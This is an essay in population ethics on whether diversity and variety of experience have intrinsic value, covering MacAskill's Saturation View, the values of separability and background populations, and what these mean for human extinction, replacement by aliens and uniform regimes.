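Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, ask whether diversity of every sort is good in itself. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank where Baum works, they took up the question because they had found surprisingly little research on it. They define diversity by how many categories a group contains, how evenly its members are spread among them, and how much the categories differ. For example, a rodent and a frog are more diverse than a rodent and a marsupial, because rodents and marsupials are both mammals.

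To separate diversity from its effects, Baum and Owe imagine that the universe is about to disappear, except for a space capsule with room for three objects that nobody will ever see. They would put in a cup, a ball and a shoe instead of three cups. They might prefer this because the objects would be the last relics of human civilisation, so they try again with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, about which we know only that they differ from one another. They would still want one of each, even if a random process made the choice. They conclude that at least some diversity is valuable in itself.

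In the capsule case, variety can't benefit anyone. But choosing one of each requires no sacrifice here, so the case can't show how much diversity is worth, and many people may not care at all what an unseen capsule contains.

Some critics have pointed to cases where diversity seems bad. Adding poor people to a rich society increases its diversity of wealth, and imprisoning more women would make prisons more diverse. Baum and Owe answer that the wealth example involves different amounts of one good thing, whereas people who value diversity usually care about different kinds of things. The prison example shows that other values can outweigh diversity, but diversity can still have some value.

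They also imagine a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible without changing anything else. They tentatively think that more diversity is always better. Too much diversity can look like a mess, and they are somewhat drawn to a moderate amount, but they suspect that this feeling comes from taste or from the limits of human minds. Given 100 objects, though, they would choose 80 to 90 kinds rather than 100, so that the number of objects of each kind would vary too.

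In a third case, a cosmic genie offers to rearrange the whole universe in the morally best way that physics allows. If some arrangement of matter produces the most wellbeing, the genie could repeat it everywhere, but the result would be extremely monotonous. Baum and Owe disagree about what to ask for. One would use diversity only to break ties between arrangements that were otherwise equally good, while the other would give up a little wellbeing for diversity. If a uniform universe contained 100 units of wellbeing and a varied one 99, they might choose differently, but if the varied one contained only 50, presumably both would choose uniformity. On either view, a bad regime's effect on people's wellbeing matters far more than its effect on variety.

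### Whether moral disagreement is valuable too

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) asks what we would hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He would hope for life instead of bare rock, and for something like reefs and rainforests instead of microbes alone. He would want some of its inhabitants to make art and jokes, and to disagree about ethics as well as art. He says he has not argued for any of this and only hopes that his readers already agree.

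Some of these preferences may have little to do with variety. The animals in a rainforest probably have richer lives than microbes, and creatures that can joke may enjoy themselves more than those that can't. The comparison between disagreement and uniformity is a better test because the inhabitants are equally sophisticated in both cases. But even there, we may prefer disagreement because it is useful. Schwitzgebel is responding to Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who point out that people who care intensely about different things collectively achieve more, and that a few unusual moral ideas, such as the abolition of slavery, turn out to be advances.

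Schwitzgebel argues that ethics is not an exception to the value of diversity, because many ethical questions have no single best answer and because a farmer's moral values, for example, are hard to separate from the rest of a farmer's way of life. One of his readers objects that if there is a fact about whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, then hoping that people will make different choices means hoping that some of them will act wrongly. Baum and Owe similarly note that people who are confident in their own moral views will think moral diversity leaves others pursuing worse aims.

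Schwitzgebel limits his claim to reasonable disagreement, and says that Nazis are not welcome. An argument from moral diversity against authoritarian lock-in seems to need some limit of this kind, because otherwise authoritarian values would also count as a valuable part of that diversity.

### Variety of experience

Livermore (2024) claims in *Valuing Diversity* that variety matters only among beings that have experiences, so he would see no value in a capsule of assorted objects. He calls his theory heteric welfarism, from the Greek word for "different". On this theory, a world can be better because people in it are better off, because welfare is more fairly distributed, or because their experiences are more varied.

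His main example is a society that sends ships to other stars, each with frozen embryos that will found a colony of about a million people. The society can build more colonies if it uses genetic copies of the same million embryos in each one. This Identical Plan produces more people, all with lives worth living, but the colonies remain very similar. The Unique Plan produces fewer people, but each colony develops differently.

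Livermore removes the practical reasons for preferring the Unique Plan. He stipulates that the Identical Plan would still result in more colonies, even though different populations might cope better with unexpected dangers, and that the colonists don't mind that others are living almost the same lives. Anyone who still thinks that the Identical Plan loses something has a reason to believe that variety of experience has final value. That doesn't show how much value it has, because a person might give up one colony in a hundred for variety but refuse to give up half of them.

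Valuing rare experiences can conflict with treating people equally. Suppose a scarce medicine can save either the members of a small group with an unusual culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. Valuing variety favours saving the small group, although each person in the other group has just as much to lose. Livermore thinks equal respect may outweigh variety here. He finds variety more plausible as a guide to decisions that mostly affect who will come into existence, as decisions about the long-term future largely do.

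### Why familiar principles favour copies

MacAskill developed the Saturation View partly because existing theories of value seem to recommend filling the universe with identical lives. In Forethought's draft, he compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of very different people all have very good lives, though some are slightly better off than others. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life.

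Two principles that almost all prominent theories accept imply that Homogeneity is better:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same beings, and in one of them nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, that world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of beings at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose that Variety contains only a poet at welfare level 10, a climber at 9 and a gardener at 8. Raising the climber and the gardener to 10 without changing what kind of lives they lead would be an improvement, by Pareto. The improved world is exactly as good as a world with three copies of the poet, each at 10, by Anonymity, because both have three people at level 10. The world with three copies of the poet must therefore be better than Variety.

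Anonymity removes variety from the argument because only welfare levels matter under that principle. MacAskill would restrict both principles to cases where the kinds of lives stay the same. Improving the climber's life as a climber still makes the world better. But replacing three different people with three poets changes the kinds of lives, so the restricted Anonymity principle doesn't apply to that step.

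The choice could become a practical one if digital minds are possible. A civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of energy and copy it perfectly as many times as its resources allow.

MacAskill supports his preference for Variety with analogies. If you could live for an extremely long time without getting bored, you would probably choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the very best one. The original *David* was worth more than any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. The South Pole example is weaker than the others, because the first explorers faced dangers and uncertainties that later visitors didn't. Their achievement might be greater even if novelty had no value in itself.

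### How the Saturation View works

On this view, every experience has a type, which depends on qualities such as whether the experience is joyful or awe-inspiring, visual or auditory, simple or complex. The type does not depend on how good the experience is for the person having it. The types form a landscape in which similar types are close together. A good experience adds welfare at the point for its type and at nearby points.

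A saturation function then turns the welfare at each point into value. More welfare always adds value, but in smaller and smaller amounts, and the value never reaches a fixed upper limit. The value of the world is the total value across the landscape minus a similar total for bad experiences. MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under many small lights. Each experience sends more current to the lights around one colour, but a colour that is already bright gets only slightly brighter.

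A simple version of the Saturation View values each type at f(x) = x/(x + 1), where x is the welfare in that type, and ignores any effect on neighbouring types. Suppose a world has 12 units of welfare, all in one type. Its value is 12/13, or about 0.92. If it instead has 3 units in each of four types, each type is worth 3/4, and the world is worth 3. The total view ranks the two worlds equally because both contain 12 units. In this version of the Saturation View, the welfare in a single type is always worth less than 1, however much there is.

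This function gives variety enormous weight. Four types with only 0.3 units each would also be worth about 0.92, so variety could make up for the loss of 90% of the welfare. Neither Baum nor Owe would accept anything like that. MacAskill's preferred version gives variety much less weight, because he thinks repetition should make little difference until there are huge numbers of near-copies. With the function x/(1 + x/1,000,000), both worlds would be worth almost exactly 12, and the varied one would be worth only about one part in 100,000 more. For populations like today's, the view would then give nearly the same results as the total view.

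A second copy of a happy person therefore adds almost as much value as the first. In this respect, the Saturation View differs from the idea that two identical experiences are one experience. On that idea, an exact copy would add nothing, but a copy who saw a slightly different shade in the background would add full value. The best future might then consist of countless lives that differed only in trivial ways, which is close to what MacAskill wants to avoid.

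MacAskill also gives a toy model with nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. Experiences in the eight outer types are at least moderately good or bad, and those in the centre are barely good or bad. Welfare in an outer type spreads equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. Welfare in the centre stays there. The function is again x/(x + 1), so the value of each cell can approach 1 but never reach it. If everyone has the same type of experience, their welfare reaches at most six cells, and the world is worth less than 6 however many people it contains. If people have experiences of all the outer types, the world's value can get arbitrarily close to 9.

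The model also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Barely good experiences can cover only the central cell, so a world of them is always worth less than 1. But MacAskill built this result into the model by assuming that low-welfare experiences cover little of the landscape. He thinks the assumption is reasonable partly because some experiences, such as a flash of creative insight, can't be barely good in the way a bicycle ride can.

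This defence works less well for whole lives. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that a life barely worth living might contain every sort of joy, along with nearly enough pain to cancel it out. If the theory counts experiences, a large enough population of such people could be better than a smaller one with marvellous lives. MacAskill accepts this implication and says he doesn't find it repugnant.

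The limit on value also gives a reason to refuse certain gambles. Suppose you can repeatedly accept a 0.1% risk of losing everything in return for ten times as much welfare. Each gamble looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance of having anything left is about 2 in 10²². On the total view, the potential gain still justifies continuing, but on the Saturation View you should stop once value is so close to its limit that ten times as much welfare would add almost nothing.

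### Whether variety only seems valuable in itself

We may prefer Variety only because of its practical benefits. Variety also hedges against moral error, since a future with many ways of life is more likely to contain some of whatever is truly good. MacAskill accepts both points but finds Homogeneity worse even after allowing for them. However, variety has nearly always had these benefits, so it is hard to know how far anyone can set them aside.

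Another explanation for preferring Variety is that the copies in Homogeneity would have worse lives. A Forethought reader notes that if the best-off person in Variety had different sorts of friends, those friends wouldn't exist in Homogeneity. Each copy would have to be deceived about having them or live entirely among copies, and either might make life worse.

We could avoid this problem by copying whole communities. But a commenter on MacAskill's later replies to his critics finds repeating an improved Earth much less disturbing than repeating a single blissful mind. Another reader imagines copying one life that includes friendship, love, sport, scholarship and art, and doubts that this would be so bad. If repetition seems less objectionable when what is repeated is richer, perhaps we object to how little a life contains rather than to its repetition. MacAskill admits that many people don't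 share his starting intuition, and that his view probably won't persuade them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better, because turning it into Variety would make particular people's lives worse and benefit nobody. MacAskill replies that the same objection would rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature apart from their effects on welfare. He adds that we don't object when someone chooses a varied life in which many moments are less than the best. If the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental, we might judge humanity as a whole the same way.

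That comparison leaves out the important fact that one person lives every part of a varied life, and can remember many of them, while nobody lives all the lives in a varied world. MacAskill's reply will therefore appeal mainly to people who already think that all lives are, morally, in some sense parts of one life. Someone who thinks welfare matters for the sake of each separate person will probably agree with Thornley.

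### Measuring similarity

Any theory of this kind also needs a way to decide how different two experiences are. Livermore suggests adapting the economist Martin Weitzman's diversity index. We start with one member of a group and keep adding whichever remaining member is closest to any already chosen, recording that distance each time, until everyone is included. The sum of the distances is the group's diversity. If a horse is 2 units from a cat, and both are 10 units from an octopus, the three score 12, whereas two identical horses and a cat score only 2.

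Setting the distances is harder than doing the arithmetic. Most people would agree that a horse's experience is more like a cat's than like an octopus's, but nobody knows whether the two distances should be 2 and 10 or 2 and 1,000. The landscape in the Saturation View has the same problem. MacAskill says that, for now, we can treat its distances as a mathematical device for producing plausible moral conclusions, and he leaves open whether they correspond to any independent fact about similarity. This makes the view flexible, but it also makes avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion weaker evidence for the view, since he chose the structure partly to get that result.

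The answer also depends on whether we compare experiences or lives. In one world, three people each have experiences X, Y and Z. In another, one person has X, Y and Z, another has X once and Y twice, and a third has X once and Z twice. Both worlds contain each experience three times, so they are equally varied if we count experiences, but only the second has any variety if we count lives. Livermore favours lives, because a single experience is hard to separate from the life around it. MacAskill leans towards experiences, because counting lives might require us to help people with unusual lives before worse-off people with ordinary ones.

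A related worry is that the view favours inequality. If moderately good lives are common and there are no rich tycoons, the view might imply that all extra resources should go to creating one. MacAskill replies that a higher level of welfare doesn't by itself create a new type. An unequal world can be better if it is also more varied, but if variety stays the same, more inequality is never an improvement.

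A more serious objection, from another Forethought reader, is that a tiny new pleasure could count for more than an immense amount of familiar happiness. In the simple version above, raising the welfare in one type from a trillion units to ten trillion adds less than a trillionth of a unit of value. A completely new pleasure worth 0.001 units of welfare adds about a billion times as much. A saturation function that levels off more slowly would confine such cases to much larger populations, but it can't remove them as long as each type has an upper limit. Because the value of an experience depends on what else exists, events among distant civilisations or in an infinite universe could also affect what we ought to do here.

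### When suffering saturates

Bad experiences are the hardest case. By default, MacAskill treats them like good ones, so each further instance of the same suffering makes the world worse by less. He weakly feels that a hell with many different tortures would be worse than one where everyone suffered the same torture, even if the total suffering were equal. Baum and Owe also tentatively prefer fewer kinds of extreme pain. Livermore thinks suffering should count the same whether it is common or rare, because otherwise an additional victim would matter less if others were already suffering in a similar way.

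On the simple version of the view, 999 units of one type of suffering have a disvalue of 0.999. Adding another 9,000 units raises this only to 0.9999, so it makes the world worse by 0.0009. A single experience worth 0.01 units of welfare, of a type nobody has had before, makes the world better by about 0.0099. Adding both therefore counts as an improvement, even though the added suffering is 900,000 times greater than the added pleasure. MacAskill calls this the problem of cheap suffering. The problem is especially troubling when judging permanent misrule, because a regime that ruled many star systems might create vast numbers of people who all suffered in much the same way.

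Letting suffering add up without limit would solve this problem, but MacAskill thinks the result would be worse, because tiny chances of enormous suffering would again dominate every decision. In his example, a billion galaxies of suffering would count as better than a far larger utopia with a minuscule chance of also containing a huge number of lives just below the level worth living. If suffering has a limit, but a higher one than happiness, some amount of suffering could be so bad that no amount of happiness would outweigh it. He isn't sure whether that is a problem.

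In his replies, MacAskill also suggests treating all bad experiences as a single type, so that a variety of tortures would be no worse than one torture repeated. But if badness still had a limit, a great deal of one kind of pain could make further pain of every kind count for less, not just further pain of that kind.

He argues that the problem isn't unique to his view. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering. You can do nothing, or take an option that will create one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, and the universe full of suffering is close enough to it, the trillion lives lower the expected value by less than the one good life raises it. Anyone who accepts such a limit and maximises expected value should therefore take the option.

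MacAskill concludes that we have to accept fanaticism, give up maximising expected value, or accept that additional suffering can add almost nothing to the badness of a world. He would make the limit on badness astronomically large, so that this happened only where there were already immense numbers of near-copies. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem in principle, and regards his view's treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it.

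## Whether variety among civilisations is a reason to preserve humanity

On the total view, human extinction would destroy little long-term value if other civilisations settled the space that humans would have used and lived just as well. But if variety is valuable in itself, such a universe might still lack something, because nobody in it would live as humans do. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* assumes that humans and aliens would create similar amounts of value, which doesn't rule out this loss, since equal amounts can come from very different lives.

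### Lives, moral outlooks and civilisations

People can live very differently and still agree about morality. Farmers, musicians and surgeons might all share the moral teachings of one church. Two neighbours with the same job and hobbies may disagree about God, animals and abortion. A galaxy might contain a thousand species that sense the world and raise children in different ways, but it will have only one moral outlook if reflection leads them all to the same ethics.

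We can infer little about either kind of variety from the number of civilisations. If every advanced civilisation looked for the experience that gives the most happiness per unit of energy, and they all found the same one, ten thousand civilisations might contain less variety than one town does now.

Permanent misrule could therefore reduce variety within humanity while leaving variety among civilisations intact. A regime that gave everyone the same schooling, religion and work would destroy most of the differences between people, but its subjects might still be unlike anyone else in the universe.

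### What only humans might contribute

*Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (Tabarrok, 2022) set out the replaceability argument. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had written with Todd about how aliens might think, replied that people could use the same reasoning about things much closer to home. He asked why you should pass on your own family's traditions if other parents will have children anyway, or worry about French or Bengali if English, Mandarin and Hindi will survive.

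Miller admitted that our concern for such things might be a mistake that evolution gave us because it makes people raise children and defend their groups. But he thought a galaxy with many languages, cultures and species would be more resilient, adaptable and interesting than one with a single way of life. He also suggested that human descendants might have kinds of experience that no other species would. Evolution may give intelligent species partly similar minds, but perhaps not similar enough for one species to replace another entirely.

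His examples support this only where the thing at risk is unusual. Closing a university may do very little harm to learning if others teach the same subjects equally well, but it does more if the university had the only scholars who could read some ancient script. We don't know which of these cases is closer to humanity's. Tabarrok answered that we can compare our own families and universities with others, but have nothing to compare humanity with, and Miller agreed that this made the question much harder.

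Resilience and adaptability are also instrumental benefits. Some of these benefits require contact, because civilisations too far apart to communicate can't learn from one another. If unique experiences are valuable for their own sake, they are valuable even if no other civilisation ever hears of them.

### How much a new kind of life adds

In the simple version of the Saturation View, *x* units of welfare of one type are worth *x*/(*x* + 1). Suppose aliens elsewhere have 12 units, all of one type, and the region that humans might settle can support another 3 units. If the aliens settle it, the value of their type rises from 12/13 to 15/16, a gain of about 0.014. If humans settle it and live lives of a new type, the gain is 3/4, which is 52 times as much. On the total view, the two gains are equal.

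In the formula for the loss from extinction, H − *c*A, H is then 0.75 and A is only 0.014, although the aliens live just as well as humans would. Even if the aliens are certain to take the whole region, human extinction loses 98% of H. Humans still add about 0.51 if only 1 of the 3 units is of a new type and the other 2 are of the aliens' type.

With the slower function *x*/(1 + *x*/1,000,000), variety hardly matters for amounts this small. But it could matter a great deal if civilisations expand to fill galaxies, because they would have far more welfare. If the aliens already have a trillion units of one type of welfare, a second trillion adds only about half a unit of value, while a trillion units of a new type add almost a million.

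New kinds of suffering count in the same way. If human survival would add 3 units of a new type of suffering, it would lower the universe's value by 0.75. If this and 3 units of a new type of happiness are equally likely, the expected contribution of survival is zero. Treating all suffering as a single type, as MacAskill suggests, would change the size of the loss, but suffering would still make the universe worse. So variety strengthens the case for survival only if human values are likely to be tolerable enough for lives to go well on balance.

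The argument also favours humans only over aliens whose kind of life would exist anyway. If humans died out and the descendants of crows built a civilisation, they would also add a new kind of life, which human survival would probably have prevented. Humans who settled every habitable planet might likewise stop other intelligent species from evolving. With the simple function, 3 units of one type are worth 0.75 and 12 are worth only 0.92, so a fairly small human population would provide most of the value its type could add. Variety is therefore a better reason for humanity to survive than for it to expand as far as possible.

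Miller's main worry was that more kinds of intelligent life might mean more catastrophic conflicts, so a galaxy might be better off with one unified and efficient civilisation. For example, two different civilisations with 3 units of welfare each would be worth 1.5 altogether if they didn't destroy each other, while a single civilisation with all 6 units would be worth 6/7, or about 0.86. Having two would be better if the risk of mutual destruction were below about 43%. On the total view, any such risk would make the single civilisation better. But a civilisation in a galaxy we can never reach adds as much variety as a nearby one, and it can't attack anyone here.

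### A hedge against bad values

Someone who sees no final value in variety might still want many civilisations as insurance. Suppose ten alien civilisations each have an independent 10% chance of reaching good values. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If humanity survives as an eleventh civilisation with the same chance, this rises to about 69%, a gain of about 3.5 percentage points. Humanity's survival would add 10 points if there were no alien civilisations, but only about 0.05 points if there were fifty.

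This gain matters most to people who think one success is nearly enough. They might believe that value has a low upper limit, which one excellent civilisation would almost reach, or they might expect a successful civilisation to teach or help the others. Someone who holds the total view should care instead about the expected number of successes. If there are eleven equal regions, an average of 1.1 will have good values whether eleven civilisations take one each or ten share them all. Dividing the regions among more civilisations makes the outcome less variable but doesn't raise the average.

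The calculation assumes that the civilisations succeed or fail independently. If reasoning leads every species to the same values, or if the same competitive pressures corrupt them all, humans will succeed only when the other ten do, and humanity's survival adds nothing to the chance that at least one civilisation succeeds. If such complete dependence is as likely as full independence, the expected gain halves to about 1.7 percentage points.

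The gain is much larger if good values are those that humans would endorse after reflection. Humans might then have a 50% chance of reaching them, and each alien species only 5%. The chance of at least one success would be 40% with the ten alien species alone and 70% if humans also survived. But most of that gain comes from humans being more likely to meet a human standard, rather than from variety.

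More civilisations also mean more chances of disaster. If each has an independent 10% chance of filling its region with suffering, adding an eleventh civilisation raises the chance that at least one will do so by the same 3.5 percentage points. People who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes may therefore prefer fewer civilisations.

The same reasoning applies within humanity. If several human societies settle different star systems and keep different values, they make several attempts at getting those values right, while a permanent world government makes only one. Forethought recommends encouraging moral reflection and exploration before anything becomes permanent, and preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. Both measures would help keep several attempts going.

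### Whether distant aliens should affect our choices

If variety matters, the importance of human survival depends partly on beings we will never meet. Many philosophers reject this kind of dependence because they accept separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice are irrelevant to which option is better. Let X and Y be two populations we could bring about, and let Z be a population that will exist either way. If separability holds, X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X is better than Y.

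A common argument for separability is that it seems absurd that a couple deciding whether to have a child should first find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Aliens in other galaxies make the problem worse, because we may never know how they live or whether they exist. And a wonderful day doesn't seem less worthwhile because a stranger in another galaxy once had one just like it.

No theory on which variety has final value can be fully separable, because whether a life is unusual depends on which other lives exist. MacAskill accepts this, but argues in Forethought's draft that the Saturation View departs from separability only in limited ways. He uses "footprint" to mean the part of the landscape of types that a population reaches. If two populations' footprints don't overlap, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. So Egyptians or aliens whose experiences are very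 different from ours don't affect the value of our lives. On theories like Hurka's, where each extra person adds less value as the total number of people grows, nearly any alien population would affect the value of ours, however different it was.

Even overlapping populations would barely affect each other's value until a type became crowded. One function MacAskill suggests is *x*/(1 + *x*ᵏ)^(1/*k*). With *k* = 10, the result stays within about one part in 10,000 of simple addition until a type reaches half its maximum value. In the rare cases where overlap matters, he finds the result reasonable, because if perfect copies of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, that would seem a good reason to create something new instead.

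MacAskill also offers a more speculative defence. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and character. If this connection doesn't require a causal link, you would have it with a distant person who happened to be just like you. Perhaps lives affect each other's value only when they are connected in this way, and so are to some extent parts of the same life. The claim that experiences within one life can affect each other's value is much less controversial.

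On these replies, the value of human lives doesn't depend on facts about distant aliens, but the comparison between our survival and our replacement by aliens still does. In the earlier example, human lives of a new type add 0.75 whether or not the aliens exist. The aliens add only 0.014 by taking our region, because they already have 12 units elsewhere. If they had none elsewhere, they would also add 0.75, and replacement would fully make up for human extinction. So to decide how bad extinction would be, we would still need to know how aliens live in places we can never reach.

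### Very large background populations

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, examine what happens to theories that aren't separable when a very large population will exist whatever we do. This background population might include past animals and people as well as distant aliens. On the average view, adding *n* people with average welfare *a* to a background of *N* beings with average welfare *b* changes the overall average by

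*n* × (*a* − *b*)/(*n* + *N*).

If *N* is far larger than any population we could create, *n* + *N* is nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends on *n* × (*a* − *b*). The average view then gives nearly the same ranking as a critical-level view, which adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below a fixed level, in this case the background average *b*.

In one example, 10¹⁰ people are alive at welfare level 1. We can either raise them to 1.5 or prevent a catastrophe, which would allow 10¹⁷ future people to live at level 2. If nobody else exists, preventing the catastrophe is about twice as valuable as raising welfare on the average view. With 10¹³ background beings at an average of zero, it is about 4,000 times as valuable, and with 10²⁰ about 40 million times. The existence of aliens could therefore make human survival more important, even if variety has no value.

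But it could also make survival bad. If the background average were 3, adding 10¹⁷ people at level 2 would make the universe worse, even though their lives would all be very good. Past animals would probably bring the average close to zero, because there have been so many and most small animals live only briefly. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. Members of alien civilisations might be more numerous still, and we have very little idea how well they live. If a typical living planet produces 10²³ wild animals, and one in a million produces a civilisation of 10³⁵ individuals, the members of those civilisations outnumber the animals a million to one. In the published version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) say that the background is plausibly orders of magnitude larger than the whole population of the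 region our actions could ever affect.

Their results apply to theories that consider only how many beings live at each level of welfare, so they don't cover the Saturation View. But in the simple version of that view, a very small addition to a type that already has *x* units is worth 1/(*x* + 1)² per unit, so an addition to a type with 12 units is worth 1/169 as much as the same addition to a new type. For small choices, we could therefore add up welfare much as on the total view, but give each type a weight that depends on how much of it already exists. This shortcut doesn't work for a choice as large as whether humanity survives, because human lives would change the weights. The weights also change when 3 units are added, which is why the ratio was 52 rather than 169.

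One might try to avoid the problem by counting only beings one's actions could affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can lead two people with the same values to a result both consider worse than an available alternative. Suppose Ann and Ben each want the highest average welfare among those in their own causal future. Ann first chooses between creating one person at level 0, who will die before Ben acts, and one person at level −1, who will live later. Ben then chooses between creating three people at level 5 and one at level 6.

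If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and creates the one at 6, so Ann's average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to count them, so he does better by creating the three people at 5, and the average is 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1. But both would have done better with the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 by Ann's count and 5 by Ben's.

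Counting distant beings creates a different problem, because others could then influence our choices by creating more beings. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that people in the Andromeda galaxy hold the total view, while people in the Milky Way hold the average view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives and send proof of it. The background average would then be close to zero, and people in the Milky Way would act almost as if they held the total view. Similarly, aliens who wanted our region could create huge numbers of human-like lives elsewhere, which would make human survival look less valuable to people who care about variety.

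### If the universe is infinite

Nobody knows whether the universe is infinite. If it is, every kind of life that physics allows may exist somewhere, and most kinds may exist infinitely many times. Human extinction would then remove no kind of life from the universe, and variety would be a much weaker reason to preserve humanity.

In the simplest version of the Saturation View for infinite worlds, a type with infinite welfare has reached its maximum value, so another life of that type adds nothing. MacAskill concedes in Forethought's draft that we may live in a universe where every type has reached its maximum. He leans towards a version that uses hyperreal numbers, which include quantities greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. In that version, another good life always makes the universe better, but only by an infinitesimal amount. This could still make survival better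 than extinction, but human lives would lose the large advantage they had as a new type.

The total view also has a problem here, because adding a finite amount of happiness to an infinite amount doesn't change the total. One response is to compare only the part of the universe that our choice changes. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that people who hold the average view could do this by using the average welfare of the infinite background as the critical level. One could define that average by measuring it in a region and letting the region grow without limit, as long as the result didn't depend on the starting point.

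Someone who values variety might try something similar and give more weight to kinds of life that are rarer in the background. Human lives could then have extra value even if there were infinitely many of them, as long as they made up a very small share of all lives. This differs from MacAskill's theory, in which the value of another life depends on how much similar welfare exists, not on how common that kind of life is.

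### Cruel outlooks and uniform regimes

The claim that every moral outlook adds value is harder to believe. A distant species might think it has a duty to torture strangers, but never meet any, and be exactly as happy as it would be with kinder beliefs. If all moral variety has value, this belief makes the universe slightly better as long as nobody else holds it. Schwitzgebel avoids this result by valuing only reasonable disagreement. But someone then has to decide which outlooks are reasonable, and people who disagree about ethics will often disagree about that too.

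MacAskill prefers to count experiences, so moral beliefs matter only through the experiences they lead to. A cruel outlook might produce new kinds of satisfaction, such as a persecutor's feeling of triumph. It would also produce victims, whose suffering would usually be much greater.

A uniform regime could still add some variety to the universe. Suppose a free humanity would spread 12 units of welfare evenly over four types that exist nowhere else, while a regime would produce all 12 units in just one of those types. As in the earlier comparison, the free future is worth 3 and the regime 0.92. If extinction is worth zero, the regime loses 69% of what extinction would lose, so it is an existential catastrophe at Greaves's 50% threshold but not at her 90% threshold. On the total view, the regime would lose nothing, because both futures contain 12 units of welfare.

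The objection that a tiny new pleasure can count for more than a great deal of familiar happiness also applies to regimes. In the alien example, a human regime whose subjects had only 0.015 units of a new type of happiness would add at least as much value as another 3 units of alien happiness. A function that levels off more slowly reduces this problem, but it also means variety can make up for less of a regime's misrule. If lives under the regime are bad on balance, variety can't make them good under either function.

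Forethought's bioweapons example includes lost diversity in the 5% loss from a world government. Someone who thinks diversity has only instrumental value would count its loss only as far as it made people worse off or slowed moral progress. Someone who thinks diversity is valuable for its own sake might consider 5% too low.

### Reasons that do not depend on aliens

Some philosophers give reasons to want humanity to survive that don't depend on comparing it with other civilisations. Samuel Scheffler (2013), in *Death and the Afterlife*, asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed, and that many activities would seem less worthwhile. A scientist might see little point in looking for a cancer treatment that would take decades to develop. Scheffler also discusses P. D.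 James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have children. Nobody dies early, but he expects that people would still lose much of their interest in what they do.

Aliens could replace only part of what people lose in Scheffler's examples. A mathematician might take some comfort in the thought that aliens would go on proving theorems. But aliens wouldn't need a treatment for human cancer, and they wouldn't continue anyone's family, orchestra or religion. People under permanent misrule might not continue these either. If a regime banned music forever, a composer who hoped to contribute to a living tradition would lose much the same thing as if everyone had died.

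In *On the Survival of Humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value and that this gives us a reason to ensure its survival. This differs from a reason to create as many happy people as possible. Someone who values tigers, for example, wants the species to continue but needn't want as many tigers as possible. An alien species capable of art, science and moral thought might also have final value. We would then have a reason to preserve each species even if the other survived.

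G. A. Cohen deals more directly with replacement in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argues that we have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. This reason can be outweighed, but not by a small improvement. It would be wrong to destroy a great painting just to make room for a slightly better one. By the same reasoning, the prospect of aliens who lived 5% better than humans wouldn't make human extinction acceptable. We would also have a reason not to destroy an alien civilisation, even if we could make better use of its planets.

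None of these reasons grows stronger in proportion to the number of people who could live in the future, so they don't make survival astronomically important as Bostrom's argument does. Nor are they reasons to preserve whatever humans create. Cohen's reason applies only to valuable things, and he didn't think it gave anyone a reason to preserve injustice. It would count against a takeover that destroyed existing ways of life, but it wouldn't become a reason to keep the resulting regime afterwards.
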